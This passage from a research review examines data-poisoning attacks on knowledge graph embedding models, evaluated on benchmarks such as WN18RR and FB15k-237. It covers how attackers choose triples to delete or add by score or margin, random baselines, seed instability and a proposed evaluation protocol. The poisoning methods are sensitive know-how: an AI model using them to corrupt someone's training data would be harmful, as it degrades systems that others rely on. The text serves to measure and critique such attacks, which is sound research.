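The researchers score the training triples with a surrogate, a stand-in model that they train themselves for 100 passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't involve a real service. They sort all the triples by score and split the list into ten equal parts. Then they draw triples at random from one part until they reach 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set, and replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. After retraining, they measure MRR on the test set. They repeat the procedure for each part with six random seeds.

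The experiments covered the five models from Kapoor and colleagues' study and three others, TransH, RotatE and DualE. TransH is a version of TransE that first projects the entities onto a plane specific to the relation. RotatE represents a relation as a rotation, and DualE combines a rotation with a shift. The table gives the average percentage fall in MRR over the eight models, using the most damaging tenth for each model.

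| Graph | Triples per entity | Most damaging scores | Random, 2% | Worst tenth, 2% | Random, 6% | Worst tenth, 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KINSHIP | 82.2 | middle to high | 3.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| UMLS | 38.6 | middle to high | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 18.7 | middle to high | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.2 | low to middle | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
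| WN18RR | 2.1 | low to middle | 3.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 |

On the three dense graphs, triples in the seventh to ninth tenths by score often did more damage than those in the highest-scoring tenth. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model relies on triples in this range but has less other evidence for them than for the highest-scoring ones. On the two sparse graphs, the most damaging triples more often came from the lower half, though the pattern varied more between models. An entity in a sparse graph has so few triples that losing one can matter even if the model never fitted that triple well. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure how much other evidence each triple had.

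DualE on WN18RR is an extreme case. Corrupting 2% of the triples from its worst tenth lowered its MRR by 37.7%, against 1.3% for random corruption. Without DualE, the average losses at 2% on WN18RR would be 6.3% and 4.1%, respectively. Random corruption at 6% also lowered DualE's MRR by 30.9%, so it seems fragile on this graph whichever triples the attacker picks.

The comparison with random corruption favours the attack. For each model, graph and budget, the attack's reported result is the largest of ten averages, chosen by test MRR, while the result for random corruption is a single average. If all ten tenths were equally damaging and the averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the largest would exceed the true value by about 1.5 points. This could account for a good part of the gaps on the dense graphs, which are between 2 and 4.3 points. Some results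 do vary in ways the budget can't explain. For Keci on FB15k-237, the worst tenth lowered MRR by 12.9% at a budget of 2% but by only 10.8% at 4%.

Memariani and colleagues also compared each tenth with random corruption, using a paired t-test that matches runs with the same seed. They made 1,200 comparisons across all the models, graphs, budgets and tenths. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30 of these would show a significant extra drop by chance. Drops due to chance would fall across all the tenths, but on the dense graphs the significant drops cluster in the upper half of the scores. The scores therefore seem to carry some information about which triples matter.

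### Could an attacker do this with queries alone?

The surrogate reasonably imitates a service that returns a raw score for any triple. A real attacker would have further problems, starting with the number of queries. Scoring every training triple in FB15k-237 takes 272,115 queries. An attacker could sample triples instead, but only one in ten would fall in the right tenth, so finding the 5,442 triples for a 2% budget would still take about 54,000 queries.

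The scores also have to be comparable across queries. The attack would work with sigmoid probabilities, which rank triples in the same order as the raw scores. It might fail if the service returned softmax probabilities, which show only how an answer compares with other answers to the same query.

Most importantly, the researchers learned which tenth did the most damage by retraining the model on every version of the poisoned graph and checking the test set. An attacker can't do this to someone else's model. An attacker who knew the general pattern could target the upper middle on a dense graph and the lower half on a sparse one, but the paper's main results don't show how much damage this fixed choice would do. The attacker could instead test the changes on their own model, but then they may not need the service at all, since the surrogate in the experiment learned everything from the training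 graph.

Even then, the attacker has to change thousands of existing triples, and random replacements would often be as absurd as (Karl, owns, Joe). Memariani and colleagues proposed using false triples that the model scores as plausible instead, but did not test this. They also did not compare their attack with the rule-based one, whose code was not public.

### Measuring the margin over competing answers

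Raw scores have another weakness, because some relations produce higher scores than others. A tenth of the triples in WN18RR, which has only 11 relations, could come mostly from one or two of them. The apparent effect of the score might then really be an effect of the relation. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, avoid this by comparing each triple only with other answers to the same query. They define its separation margin as

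Sep(h, r, t) = f(h, r, t) − b(h, r),

where b(h, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores f(h, r, e) over all entities e that the training graph doesn't list as tails for h and r.

In the earlier DistMult example, (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) scores 8 and (Karl, owns, Account42) scores 7. Suppose the 99th percentile of the competing tails' scores is 10 for "affiliated with" and 5 for "owns". The margin is then 8 − 10 = −2 for the first triple and 7 − 5 = 2 for the second. The first triple has the higher score, but the model separates it less well from the alternatives.

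A triple with a positive margin doesn't necessarily rank first. On FB15k-237, 1% of the entities is about 145, so roughly that many unlisted entities rank above a triple exactly at the boundary. On WN18RR, the number is about 409. Nations, the smallest graph in the study, has only 14 entities, so the boundary is close to the best competitor's score. The same margin can therefore correspond to very different ranks on different graphs.

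Memariani and colleagues sorted the training triples by margin and deleted between 2% and 10% of them from one of five regions: the lowest margins, the highest, or the band 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the way up the list. To add triples, they copied a training triple and replaced its tail with an unlisted one, chosen from a low, middle or high region of the competing tails' margins. They tested six of the earlier models on seven graphs. The new graphs are Nations and CoDEx-S, a general-knowledge graph with 2,034 entities.

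The experiments were also repeated without using the scores of the model under attack. Instead, several other models each rank the triples by margin, and the attack uses the average rank. It can't average the margins because their scales differ too much between models. On WN18RR, for example, the mean margin was 13.4 for DistMult and 2.7 for RotatE.

The table shows the largest changes in MRR, in percent, with a budget of 10%. Each value is the median, over the six models, of each model's most extreme change across the five regions and a random selection.

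| Graph | Drop from deletions, own scores | Drop from deletions, other models' scores | Drop from additions, own scores | Gain from additions, own scores | Gain from additions, other models' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nations | 11 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| KINSHIP | 15 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| UMLS | 24 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| FB15k-237 | 16 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| CoDEx-S | 17 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
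| NELL-995-h100 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| WN18RR | 20 | 29 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

#### Deletions

The most damaging deletions usually came from the three middle bands. Deleting the lowest-margin triples often had little effect, presumably because the model had barely learned them, and the highest-margin triples may have plenty of other support. The same group found a similar pattern with raw scores on dense graphs, but on sparse graphs low scores often marked the most damaging triples.

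Memariani and colleagues caution that a low margin can also mean that a query has many good answers. True tails that are missing from the graph count as competitors, and their high scores raise the boundary. This is especially relevant for WN18RR, where most triples belong to relations that link one entity to many. A triple with a modest margin may therefore be important evidence, and the model may have learned it well.

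#### Additions that hurt and additions that help

Additions did less damage than deletions on every graph, as in most of the targeted studies. The most harmful additions usually had low margins. Training on them forces the model to accept answers it had ranked well below the alternatives.

High-margin additions often improved accuracy instead. Some of them are probably true facts missing from the graph, so adding them resembles self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. When the additions were chosen using other models' scores, adding triples equal to 4% of WN18RR raised ComplEx's MRR by 24.7%. An attacker who adds only false triples that the model scores as very plausible may therefore barely reduce its overall accuracy, or even improve it.

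The gains may partly come from adding test triples to the training data. The procedure, as the paper describes it, checks that an added triple is not already in the training graph, but doesn't check whether it is in the test set. The triples outside the training graph that a model scores highest probably include some test triples, and training on those would directly raise the test MRR. This could also explain why using other models' scores gave larger gains on NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, since triples chosen with those scores may include test triples that the model under attack had ranked poorly. The paper doesn't report how many of the added triples were in the test set.

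#### How far models share the pattern

Choosing deletions with other models' scores worked about as well as using the model's own scores, and better on WN18RR. The attacker therefore needs only the graph and enough computing power to train a few models. Memariani and colleagues conclude that the margins reflect something common to link prediction rather than something specific to one scoring function. The six models differed in sensitivity, though. When each model's own scores were used to choose deletions on NELL-995-h100, the largest drop at a 10% budget was 6.5% for MuRE and 13.7% for RotatE.

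Individual differences of this size are hard to interpret because the study seems to have run each setting only once. Its 5,082 experiments equal the number of different settings. For example, a random deletion probably caused the study's largest drop, 60.9% for Keci on FB15k-237. The same maximum appears whether the attack used Keci's own scores or those of other models, and random deletion is the only selection method the two versions share. At a budget of 8%, Keci's largest drop in the version using its own scores was only 12.3%.

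## How much of a measured drop is due to the attack

Retraining an embedding model changes its predictions somewhat, even on an identical graph, so single results such as Keci's 60.9% drop are hard to interpret. This variation also biases many targeted studies toward larger drops, because they attack only facts that the original model ranked first. These facts start with a reciprocal rank of 1, the highest possible value, so any change in their rank lowers MRR.

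Suppose a model ranks 100 facts first every time it trains, and ranks another 200 first in half of its runs and second in the other half. In the first run, 200 facts come first, and a researcher takes these as targets, with an MRR of 1. In the second run, about 50 of them slip to second place, so the targets' MRR is

(150 · 1 + 50 · ½) / 200 = 0.875,

although nobody has edited the graph. About 50 of the facts that were second the first time have meanwhile moved up to first. The MRR over all 300 facts is 0.83 in both runs, so the test set as a whole gives no sign of the change. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

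### Subtracting the random baseline

The instance-attribution experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues include a control that allows a rough correction. For each target, they deleted one random triple from anywhere in the graph and then retrained. The targets would probably have lost as much MRR without an attack as they did in this control, so the table subtracts that loss from the drop caused by the most damaging deletions. Every starting MRR was 1.00.

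| Benchmark | Model | Random deletion, anywhere | Best attack | Total drop | Drop beyond random | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 96% |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 94% |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 99% |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 85% |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 27% |
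| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 20% |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 21% |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 34% |

On WN18RR, subtracting the random baseline hardly changes the reported drop for the multiplicative models. On FB15k-237, it removes between two thirds and four fifths of the drop. For DistMult, only 0.12 of the 0.44 drop exceeds the baseline. Additions on FB15k-237 have even less effect beyond the baseline. The best ones lowered DistMult's MRR by 0.39, of which 0.05 exceeds the baseline, and TransE's by 0.29, of which 0.02 does.

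The control that deletes a random neighbour of the target splits the remaining drop into the part caused by losing any neighbour and the further part caused by losing the neighbour the attack chose. For DistMult on WN18RR, the first part was about 0.10 and the second was 0.62. On FB15k-237, they were 0.02 and 0.10.

Subtracting the baseline drop only approximates the attack's effect. The attack can't take first place from a target that would have lost it anyway, so the corrected figure may understate the effect on more stable targets. DistMult's loss on FB15k-237 is 18% when measured against the random baseline of 0.68 instead of 1.00.

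### Why the random baseline falls

The 2021 study does not include a run that retrains on the unedited graph, so we can only infer that selection and retraining variation cause the baseline's fall. The deletions themselves are unlikely to be why 47% of DistMult's queries lost first place, because even a target with 1,000 neighbouring triples would lose only 0.4 of them on average.

Betz and colleagues' corrected re-run includes the missing control. On FB15k-237, retraining DistMult without edits lowered the MRR of its targets by 0.135, and random deletions lowered it no further. This drop is less than half of the original 0.32, and the original method of computing ranks probably accounts for much of the difference.

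Correcting the ranks shrinks both the attack's effect and the baseline's fall. In the re-run, the most effective deletions lowered DistMult's MRR by 0.183, which is 0.048 more than retraining alone did. That excess is 26% of the drop, almost the same share as in the original study. The share is 21% for ComplEx and 20% for ConvE.

The inference-pattern paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues also fits the selection account. Its targets only had to rank in the top ten, so many ranks could improve as well as worsen. Random additions anywhere in FB15k-237 lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.61 to 0.55, a much smaller drop than in the other study, even though the experiment added thousands of triples instead of 100. DistMult's Hits@1 rose from 0.38 to 0.40 or 0.41. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two papers also used different loss functions.

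Lonardi and colleagues also attacked top-ranked facts in FB15k-237 with ComplEx, but the MRR was still 0.973 after CRIAGE's deletions. Retraining can't have lowered their targets' MRR by much more than 0.03, compared with about 0.15 in Betz and colleagues' re-run. The difference could be due to training settings or to the 50 facts they happened to draw. A baseline measured in one experiment therefore can't correct the results of another, even with the same model and graph.

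### Predictions that change with the random seed

Training involves several random choices, each determined by a number called a random seed. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured how much predictions change when only the seed changes. They trained seven models on three graphs with five seeds each. They also varied four sources of chance separately: the starting values of the embeddings, the order of the triples, the choice of negatives, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. In another test, they kept every seed fixed and changed only the graphics processor (GPU), using five types.

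The table gives the mean and standard deviation of MRR on the whole test set over five runs, with all the seeds changed together between runs. The Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, is trained here only on triples.

| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | 0.422 ± 0.001 | 0.312 ± 0.002 | 0.413 ± 0.003 |
| ComplEx | 0.435 ± 0.001 | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 0.396 ± 0.002 |
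| ConvE | 0.410 ± 0.003 | 0.324 ± 0.001 | 0.434 ± 0.003 |
| TransE | 0.194 ± 0.002 | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 0.348 ± 0.001 |
| RotatE | 0.326 ± 0.039 | 0.288 ± 0.001 | 0.359 ± 0.003 |
| R-GCN | 0.415 ± 0.001 | too large for the GPU | 0.350 ± 0.017 |
| Transformer | 0.269 ± 0.010 | 0.295 ± 0.001 | 0.360 ± 0.006 |

These averages are very stable, apart from RotatE on WN18RR and a few smaller exceptions, but the individual answers are not. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs agreed on the top answer for at most about 60% of queries. On average, two RotatE runs shared 4.3 of their top ten answers on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. For nearly a quarter of the FB15k-237 queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five RotatE runs. TransE was much steadier, with 80% to 100% agreement on the top answer and nearly eight shared entities in the top ten.

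The embeddings also differed between runs. Méroué and colleagues compared two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 and found that an entity kept on average only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours.

Each source of randomness alone produced about as much instability as all of them together, and so did a change of GPU. An attack study therefore can't remove the instability by fixing the seed, since deleting even one triple can change the composition of the training batches. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used a shared cluster with three types of GPU, so some clean and poisoned models may have been trained on different hardware. Better tuning doesn't reliably help either, because although the worst settings were the least stable, the best were not consistently more stable than average ones.

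#### How far this explains the baseline

The seed study shows that rankings change enough for selection to matter, but its figures can't simply replace the random baseline. They cover all test queries, and on FB15k-237 the top answer is wrong for most of these. When one wrong answer replaces another at the top, the correct answer's rank may not change. The most relevant measure is ambiguity, the share of queries for which at least two runs disagree on whether the correct answer is in the top ten. It was low for most models, which is compatible with the falling baseline because a target that drops from first to third stays in the top ten but loses two thirds of its reciprocal rank. Ambiguity for first place would be a much better test, but the paper reports it only for the top ten.

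TransE provides a partial check because it is the most stable model across seeds, so its score should drop least when its targets are edited only at random. This was true on FB15k-237, where TransE fell to 0.75 and the other three models fell to between 0.63 and 0.68.

The WN18RR results are harder to reconcile with the seed study. Answers on WN18RR also varied between seeds, but random deletions lowered the results for the multiplicative models' targets by at most 0.04, probably because most of these targets have their mirrored triple in the training set, which keeps them well ahead of other answers in every run. If so, retraining variation mainly affects facts that the model ranks first by a narrow margin, and FB15k-237 has more such targets.

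### Other obstacles to comparing studies

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose each model's targets on FB15k-237 from its own top-ranked facts, 1,238 for ComplEx and 901 for ConvE. If ConvE has a lower MRR than ComplEx after an attack, it may be because ConvE is more fragile or because its targets were easier to disrupt. *LLMAtKGE* avoids this ambiguity by using the same targets for all four models.

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave every method the triples around both of the target's entities. This makes the comparison within their study fairer, but it also changes the older methods, so a weak result for one of them in the re-run doesn't show that its original result was wrong. The choice of neighbourhood also affects the random control, since a random triple from a small neighbourhood is more likely to be one the target depends on.

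When a study retrains once for all targets, an edit meant for one target can affect another. Retraining separately for each target would avoid this, but at 15 minutes per run on FB15k-237, 100 targets would take 25 hours for each attack. The inference-pattern paper also removes duplicate edits before retraining, so it may add fewer triples than the budget allows.

**Small samples.** After random deletions on FB15k-237, DistMult still ranked the correct answer first for 53% of queries, and the other queries had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.32. With that much spread, the MRR of 100 targets has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the difference between two such MRRs has a standard error of about 0.05 if they are independent. The gap of 0.12 for deletions is more than twice that, but the gaps of 0.02 to 0.05 for additions are too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing the two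 results for each target would be more precise, but the paper reports only averages.

The same percentage drop in MRR is a smaller absolute drop for a model that starts with a lower score. In the inference-pattern paper, the best attacks on WN18RR lowered both ConvE's and TransE's MRR by about a third, but ConvE fell by 0.31 (from 0.92 to 0.61) and TransE by 0.12 (from 0.36 to 0.24).

### What researchers propose for evaluation

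Sharma and colleagues note in their survey of resilience that attack studies lack a formal definition of robustness, and they offer one. They call a model adversarially robust if the ratio of its expected losses on two graphs that differ by at most Δ stays within a bound ε, which is ideally close to 1. For accidental noise, they require the ratio to be approximately 1. They don't specify how to measure the difference between graphs, but it could be the number of edited triples.

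The definition makes the budget explicit, which helps when comparing attacks, but it suits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. Ruining the predictions for 100 of the 20,438 test facts in FB15k-237 can lower the overall MRR by at most 0.005, and the average loss may also barely change. Sharma and colleagues say the definition could be extended to the score of a single triple. The definition would also have to specify that the expected loss is an average over training runs, since two runs on the same graph differ even without an attack.

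Lonardi and colleagues, who study deletions as explanations of predictions, recommend choosing targets with equal starting ranks, testing more of them, and reporting several metrics together with the number of triples removed. By their standard, one method is better than another only if it does at least as well on both effect and number of deletions, and strictly better on one of them. In their experiment, Kelpie, an explanation method by Rossi and colleagues, lowered MRR to 0.821 by deleting an average of 3.92 triples per target. Zhang and colleagues' attack deleted only one triple per target but lowered MRR only to 0.89, so neither method is better by this standard.

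Lonardi and colleagues also criticise MRR for weighting changes near the top so heavily. Suppose two targets both start at rank 2. If one attack moves them to ranks 3 and 3 and another to 2 and 4, the total change is the same, but the MRRs are 0.33 and 0.38. They suggest reporting the mean change in rank as well, but acknowledge that outliers distort it. This is a serious problem on WN18RR, where the same deletion moved one of Bhardwaj's targets by 6,700 to 40,000 places. Among 100 targets, that target alone would add 67 to 400 places to the mean, so the median change would be safer there.

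### A protocol for measuring an attack

The steps below would separate an attack's effect from selection and retraining variation. The right-hand column gives the origin of each part.

| Step | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Train the clean model with five seeds and choose targets that have the same rank in most runs. | Equal starting ranks: Lonardi and colleagues. Selection over several runs: inferred from the seed study. |
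| Measure the targets' starting MRR on five new clean runs, which played no part in choosing them. | Inferred from the selection effect. |
| Attack the same facts in every model, and report how many facts qualified. | Shared targets: *LLMAtKGE*. Reporting the number: inferred from the small TransE sample. |
| Define one neighbourhood for all methods, and report how many triples each attack changed after removing duplicates. | Shared neighbourhood: Bhardwaj and colleagues. Reporting the number of triples: Lonardi and colleagues. |
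| Settle the attack's variant and settings on separate targets before the test. | Inferred from studies that report the best of several variants. |
| Include random edits anywhere and random edits in the neighbourhood as controls. | Bhardwaj and colleagues. |
| On graphs with symmetric relations, also delete the target's mirrored triple as a simple baseline. | Inferred from the deletions on WN18RR. |
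| Retrain five times for each attack and control, on one type of GPU. | Five runs: Betz and colleagues. One type of GPU: inferred from Méroué and colleagues. |
| For some targets, apply the edits separately and check whether the result differs from the pooled one. | Separate edits: Yang and colleagues' study of medical abstracts. The comparison: inferred from the pooling problem. |
| Report MRR, Hits@k and the change in rank for each target, and the difference from each control with its uncertainty. | Several metrics and results per target: Lonardi and colleagues. Differences from controls: inferred from the baseline correction. |

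For one model and one attack with pooled edits, the main experiment needs 25 training runs: five to choose the targets, five to measure their starting MRR, and five each for the attack and the two random controls. At 15 minutes per run on FB15k-237, that takes just over six hours.

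## How vulnerability depends on the scoring function and the graph

Researchers often attribute an attack's success to the model (DistMult is shallow, TransE is additive) or to the graph (WN18RR is sparse). A short calculation shows that scoring functions react differently to one false triple, but in experiments that retrain the models, the same model can look robust on one graph and fragile on another.

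### One training step on an added triple

Suppose the attacker adds a triple (h′, r′, t) with the same tail as the target (h, r, t), and training takes a single step on it. For simplicity, assume that only the tail's embedding changes. With the binary loss, it changes by s(1 − p) times the gradient of the added triple's score with respect to that embedding, where s is the step size and p is the probability the model gives the added triple.

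In DistMult, this gradient is z′ and the target's score is z · t, where, as in CRIAGE's estimate, z and z′ are the products of the head and relation vectors. The step therefore changes the target's score by

s(1 − p) z · z′.

The change grows with the lengths of the two vectors. The same formula holds for ComplEx (with complex products) and ConvE, which also multiply the tail by a vector that depends only on the head and relation.

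In TransE with Euclidean distance, the gradient is (h′ + r′ − t) / ‖h′ + r′ − t‖, which always has length 1. The tail therefore moves by at most s, and its distance from h + r can't change by more than it moves:

|change in the target's score| ≤ s(1 − p) ≤ s.

In the earlier DistMult example, the target (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) has z = (3, 2) and a score of 8. Suppose the attacker adds (Ann, employs, Joe), with Ann = (−1, 2) and employs = (4, 1), so that z′ = (−4, 2). This triple scores −6, so p is almost zero. With a step size of 0.1, the target's score changes by 0.1 · (3·(−4) + 2·2) = −0.8. Doubling the length of Ann's vector would make the score fall by 1.6, and doubling Karl's as well would make it fall by 3.2.

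In the TransE example, Karl plus "affiliated with" is (3, 1) and Joe is at (3, 2), so the target scores −1. If Ann plus "employs" is (0, 6), the false triple misses Joe by (−3, 4), a distance of 5. The step moves Joe by 0.1 in that direction, to (2.94, 2.08), which lowers the target's score by 0.08. The drop would be the same if the false triple missed by 10 in the same direction.

The two models' scores have different scales, but the step still affects DistMult more when measured relative to Joe's lead over Bob. It reduces that lead by 11% in DistMult and 2.5% in TransE.

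### Why full retraining can reverse the result

The limit in TransE applies to each training step separately, and training takes many steps. Fifty steps of 0.1 could move Joe to (0, 6), where the target would score −5.83.

In DistMult, the push on Joe's embedding fades once the false triple has a high score, and a longer z′ produces that score after a smaller move. Suppose training moves the embedding along z′ until the false triple scores 2. With z′ = (−4, 2), the embedding ends up at (0.4, 1.8) and the target's score falls by 3.2. With z′ twice as long, the embedding ends up at (0.6, 1.7) and the target's score falls by 2.8. Doubling z′ therefore slightly reduces the damage here, although it doubled the damage after one step.

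The other training triples also affect Joe's embedding, and retraining moves it toward a position that fits them all. DistMult only requires certain dot products to be large, which many positions satisfy. With Joe at (0.86, 2.71), the target still scores 8 and the false triple scores 2, so the model can learn the false triple without lowering the target's score. TransE can't do this by moving Joe alone, because the positions that best fit the two triples are 5.83 apart. This example ignores the negatives and the movement of the other embeddings, but it suggests that a false triple may conflict with true ones more in TransE than in DistMult.

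The optimiser matters too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained their models with AdaGrad, which scales each step according to the size of earlier gradients, so doubling the gradient does not necessarily double the step.

In the instance-attribution paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues, one random addition near each target in WN18RR hurt TransE but barely affected the multiplicative models. This also contradicts a simple reading of the one-step result.

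### The four models side by side

The table shows the targets' MRR on WN18RR before and after each targeted attack. For deletions, it shows the lowest MRR among attacks that were compared with random deletions in the same experiment. The additions come from the inference-pattern paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the last column shows the attack with the least effect in either of their 2021 papers. "Beyond random" is the MRR after random edits minus the MRR after the attack.

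| Model | Most damaging deletions | Beyond random | Most damaging additions | Beyond random | Weakest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | *LLMAtKGE*, 1.00 to 0.21 | 0.67 | symmetry, 0.90 to 0.57 | 0.29 | CRIAGE additions, 1.00 to 0.98 |
| ComplEx | *LLMAtKGE*, 1.00 to 0.21 | 0.66 | symmetry, 0.89 to 0.56 | 0.28 | inversion, 0.89 to 0.86 |
| ConvE | *LLMAtKGE*, 1.00 to 0.14 | 0.72 | symmetry, 0.92 to 0.61 | 0.29 | Zhang and colleagues' additions, 1.00 to 0.99 |
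| TransE | Zhang and colleagues' attack, 1.00 to 0.54 | 0.28 | symmetry, 0.36 to 0.24 | 0.04 | composition, 0.36 to 0.57 |

The three multiplicative models are almost equally vulnerable to the best attacks, and TransE looks much safer. For every model, the choice of attack makes far more difference than the choice among the multiplicative models.

Even TransE's advantage disappears on FB15k-237, where the best deletions in the instance-attribution paper beat random ones by about the same small amount on all four models. The models' robustness ranking on WN18RR therefore doesn't hold on the other main benchmark.

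### Are shallow models more fragile?

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that "shallow" models such as DistMult, ComplEx and TransE are vulnerable to naive attacks. They warn that these models' good accuracy may be brittle. On WN18RR, comparing triple vectors was enough to find very damaging deletions for DistMult and ComplEx, but not for ConvE.

This supports the narrower claim that shallow models take less computation to attack. The attack that compares gradients took longer, but it lowered ConvE's MRR more than any attack in that study lowered the shallow models' MRR. Betz and colleagues' rule-based attack, which doesn't use the model, also did more damage to ConvE than to DistMult. An attacker who can read the graph therefore gains little from knowing that a model is shallow.

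TransE is also shallow, yet its performance fell the least after deletions on WN18RR. The models differ in many ways besides depth, and none of the studies compares versions of one model that differ only in depth.

### Is ConvE more robust?

The main support for this claim comes from the additions that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested in 2019. They concluded that DistMult resists random additions better and ConvE resists chosen ones better. ConvE still resists chosen additions better in all four of their comparisons after subtracting the effect of random additions. The table shows how many more percentage points Hits@1 fell with the strongest version of CRIAGE than with random additions.

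| Targets | DistMult | ConvE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YAGO3-10, all | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| WN18, all | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| YAGO3-10, least certain | 38.3 | 28.2 |
| WN18, least certain | 17.7 | 11.3 |

The pattern did not hold for every relation. On YAGO3-10, the basic version of CRIAGE hurt DistMult more than ConvE on "plays for" and "is married to", but hurt ConvE more on "is connected to".

The attack could also explain the difference. CRIAGE ignores changes to ConvE's filters and matrix, so it may estimate effects more accurately for DistMult and therefore choose more effective additions against that model.

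ConvE may resist some additions a little better than other models, but there is no good case for calling it robust in general. Yang and colleagues' study of false medical abstracts gives some independent evidence of this resistance, since ConvE reacted less than DistMult and ComplEx to one false link between a drug and a disease. But after deletions, ConvE has the lowest MRR of the four models in both the instance-attribution paper and *LLMAtKGE*. The symmetry attack lowered ConvE's MRR by about as much as DistMult's.

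### Does TransE resist attack?

The gap on WN18RR is large, but the first experiment to show it tested the models on different facts. According to the appendix of the instance-attribution paper, eight of TransE's 15 targets link a word to its topic area, and the rest concern parts, members or instances. None has a symmetric relation, so an attacker couldn't ruin these predictions by deleting a mirrored triple, which worked on many of the multiplicative models' targets.

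*LLMAtKGE* provides better support because it used only targets that all four models ranked first. Its most damaging deletions lowered TransE to 0.54 and the other models to 0.21 or lower. Random deletions alone lowered TransE to 0.73, so choosing what to delete accounts for only 0.19 of its drop.

Other deletion results weaken the claim. In the original study by Zhang and colleagues, one deletion per target reduced TransE's MRR on WN18 by more than two thirds. When Rossi and colleagues re-ran that attack on WN18RR, TransE lost slightly more than ComplEx.

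TransE has no clear advantage against additions either. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* found that most models withstood additions better than deletions, but TransE was an exception. Rule-based additions equal to 10% of FB15k-237 lowered its Hits@10 by 12%, compared with 5% for DistMult and 4% for ComplEx. Even random additions lowered TransE's Hits@10 by 8%, while slightly raising that of the other two. This is consistent with false triples conflicting with true ones more in TransE.

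TransH, a close relative of TransE, shows a similar weakness. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues added triples equal to 10% of WN18RR, and the most damaging choice of triples lowered TransH's MRR by 14.2%. The figures for DistMult and ComplEx were 3.6% and 1.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The evidence suggests that on WN18RR, TransE depends less on a single decisive triple than the multiplicative models do. But it is at least as sensitive as they are when an attacker adds many false triples.

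### Sparse and dense graphs

WN18RR has about 2.1 training triples per entity and FB15k-237 about 18.8. Since each triple involves two entities, the average entity appears in about 4 triples in WN18RR and 38 in FB15k-237. Deleting one of those triples removes about a quarter of the direct evidence about the entity in WN18RR and less than 3% in FB15k-237.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked the neighbourhoods of their targets, in case these were unusual, and found the same contrast. They compared medians because the FB15k-237 targets varied widely in their number of neighbours. A graph with a high average number of neighbours can still contain entities that have few and are easy to attack.

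But the graphs differ in more than density, because WN18RR also has many mirrored triples, each of which can provide most of the evidence for a fact. The older benchmarks, WN18 and FB15k, allow a comparison between graphs that both have mirrored or inverse triples. Zhang and colleagues cut RESCAL's MRR almost to zero on sparse WN18 with one deletion per target, while four deletions per target on the much denser FB15k cut it by only a third. Density therefore probably does matter when the attacker has a fixed number of edits per target.

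#### Attacks that change a fixed share of the graph

Density predicts vulnerability much less reliably when the budget is a percentage. The table shows each graph's density and its median loss from the 10% deletions by Memariani and colleagues.

| Graph | Training triples per entity | Fall in MRR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nations | 114 | 11 |
| KINSHIP | 82 | 15 |
| UMLS | 39 | 24 |
| FB15k-237 | 19 | 16 |
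| CoDEx-S | 16 | 17 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.2 | 12 |
| WN18RR | 2.1 | 20 |

UMLS has 18 times as many triples per entity as WN18RR, but five of the six models lost more accuracy on UMLS. NELL-995-h100 is almost as sparse as WN18RR and had one of the smallest losses of accuracy. The rank correlation between sparsity and the fall in MRR is only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with seven graphs.

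These exceptions are consistent with the argument about single deletions, because deleting 10% of a graph removes, on average, 10% of an entity's triples, whether it has 4 or 38. Sparse graphs are still at some disadvantage, because an entity with only one triple has a 10% chance of losing it, while an entity with 38 will almost certainly keep most of them.

The contrast between NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR suggests that the kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. WN18RR uses a few relations very heavily. Memariani and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly a graph's facts are spread across its relations. The entropy is 2.23 bits for WN18RR and 4.19 bits for NELL-995-h100, equivalent to about 5 and 18 equally common relations. Facts in WN18RR may therefore have fewer independent kinds of support, but the study doesn't test this.

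#### YAGO3-10 and WN18

Comparing YAGO3-10 with WN18 only partly supports the density argument. YAGO3-10 has 8.8 training triples per entity and WN18 has 3.5, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues claim that models trained on YAGO3-10 are more robust. However, the models trained on WN18 are more robust when losses are measured in relative terms, and also on the least certain facts.

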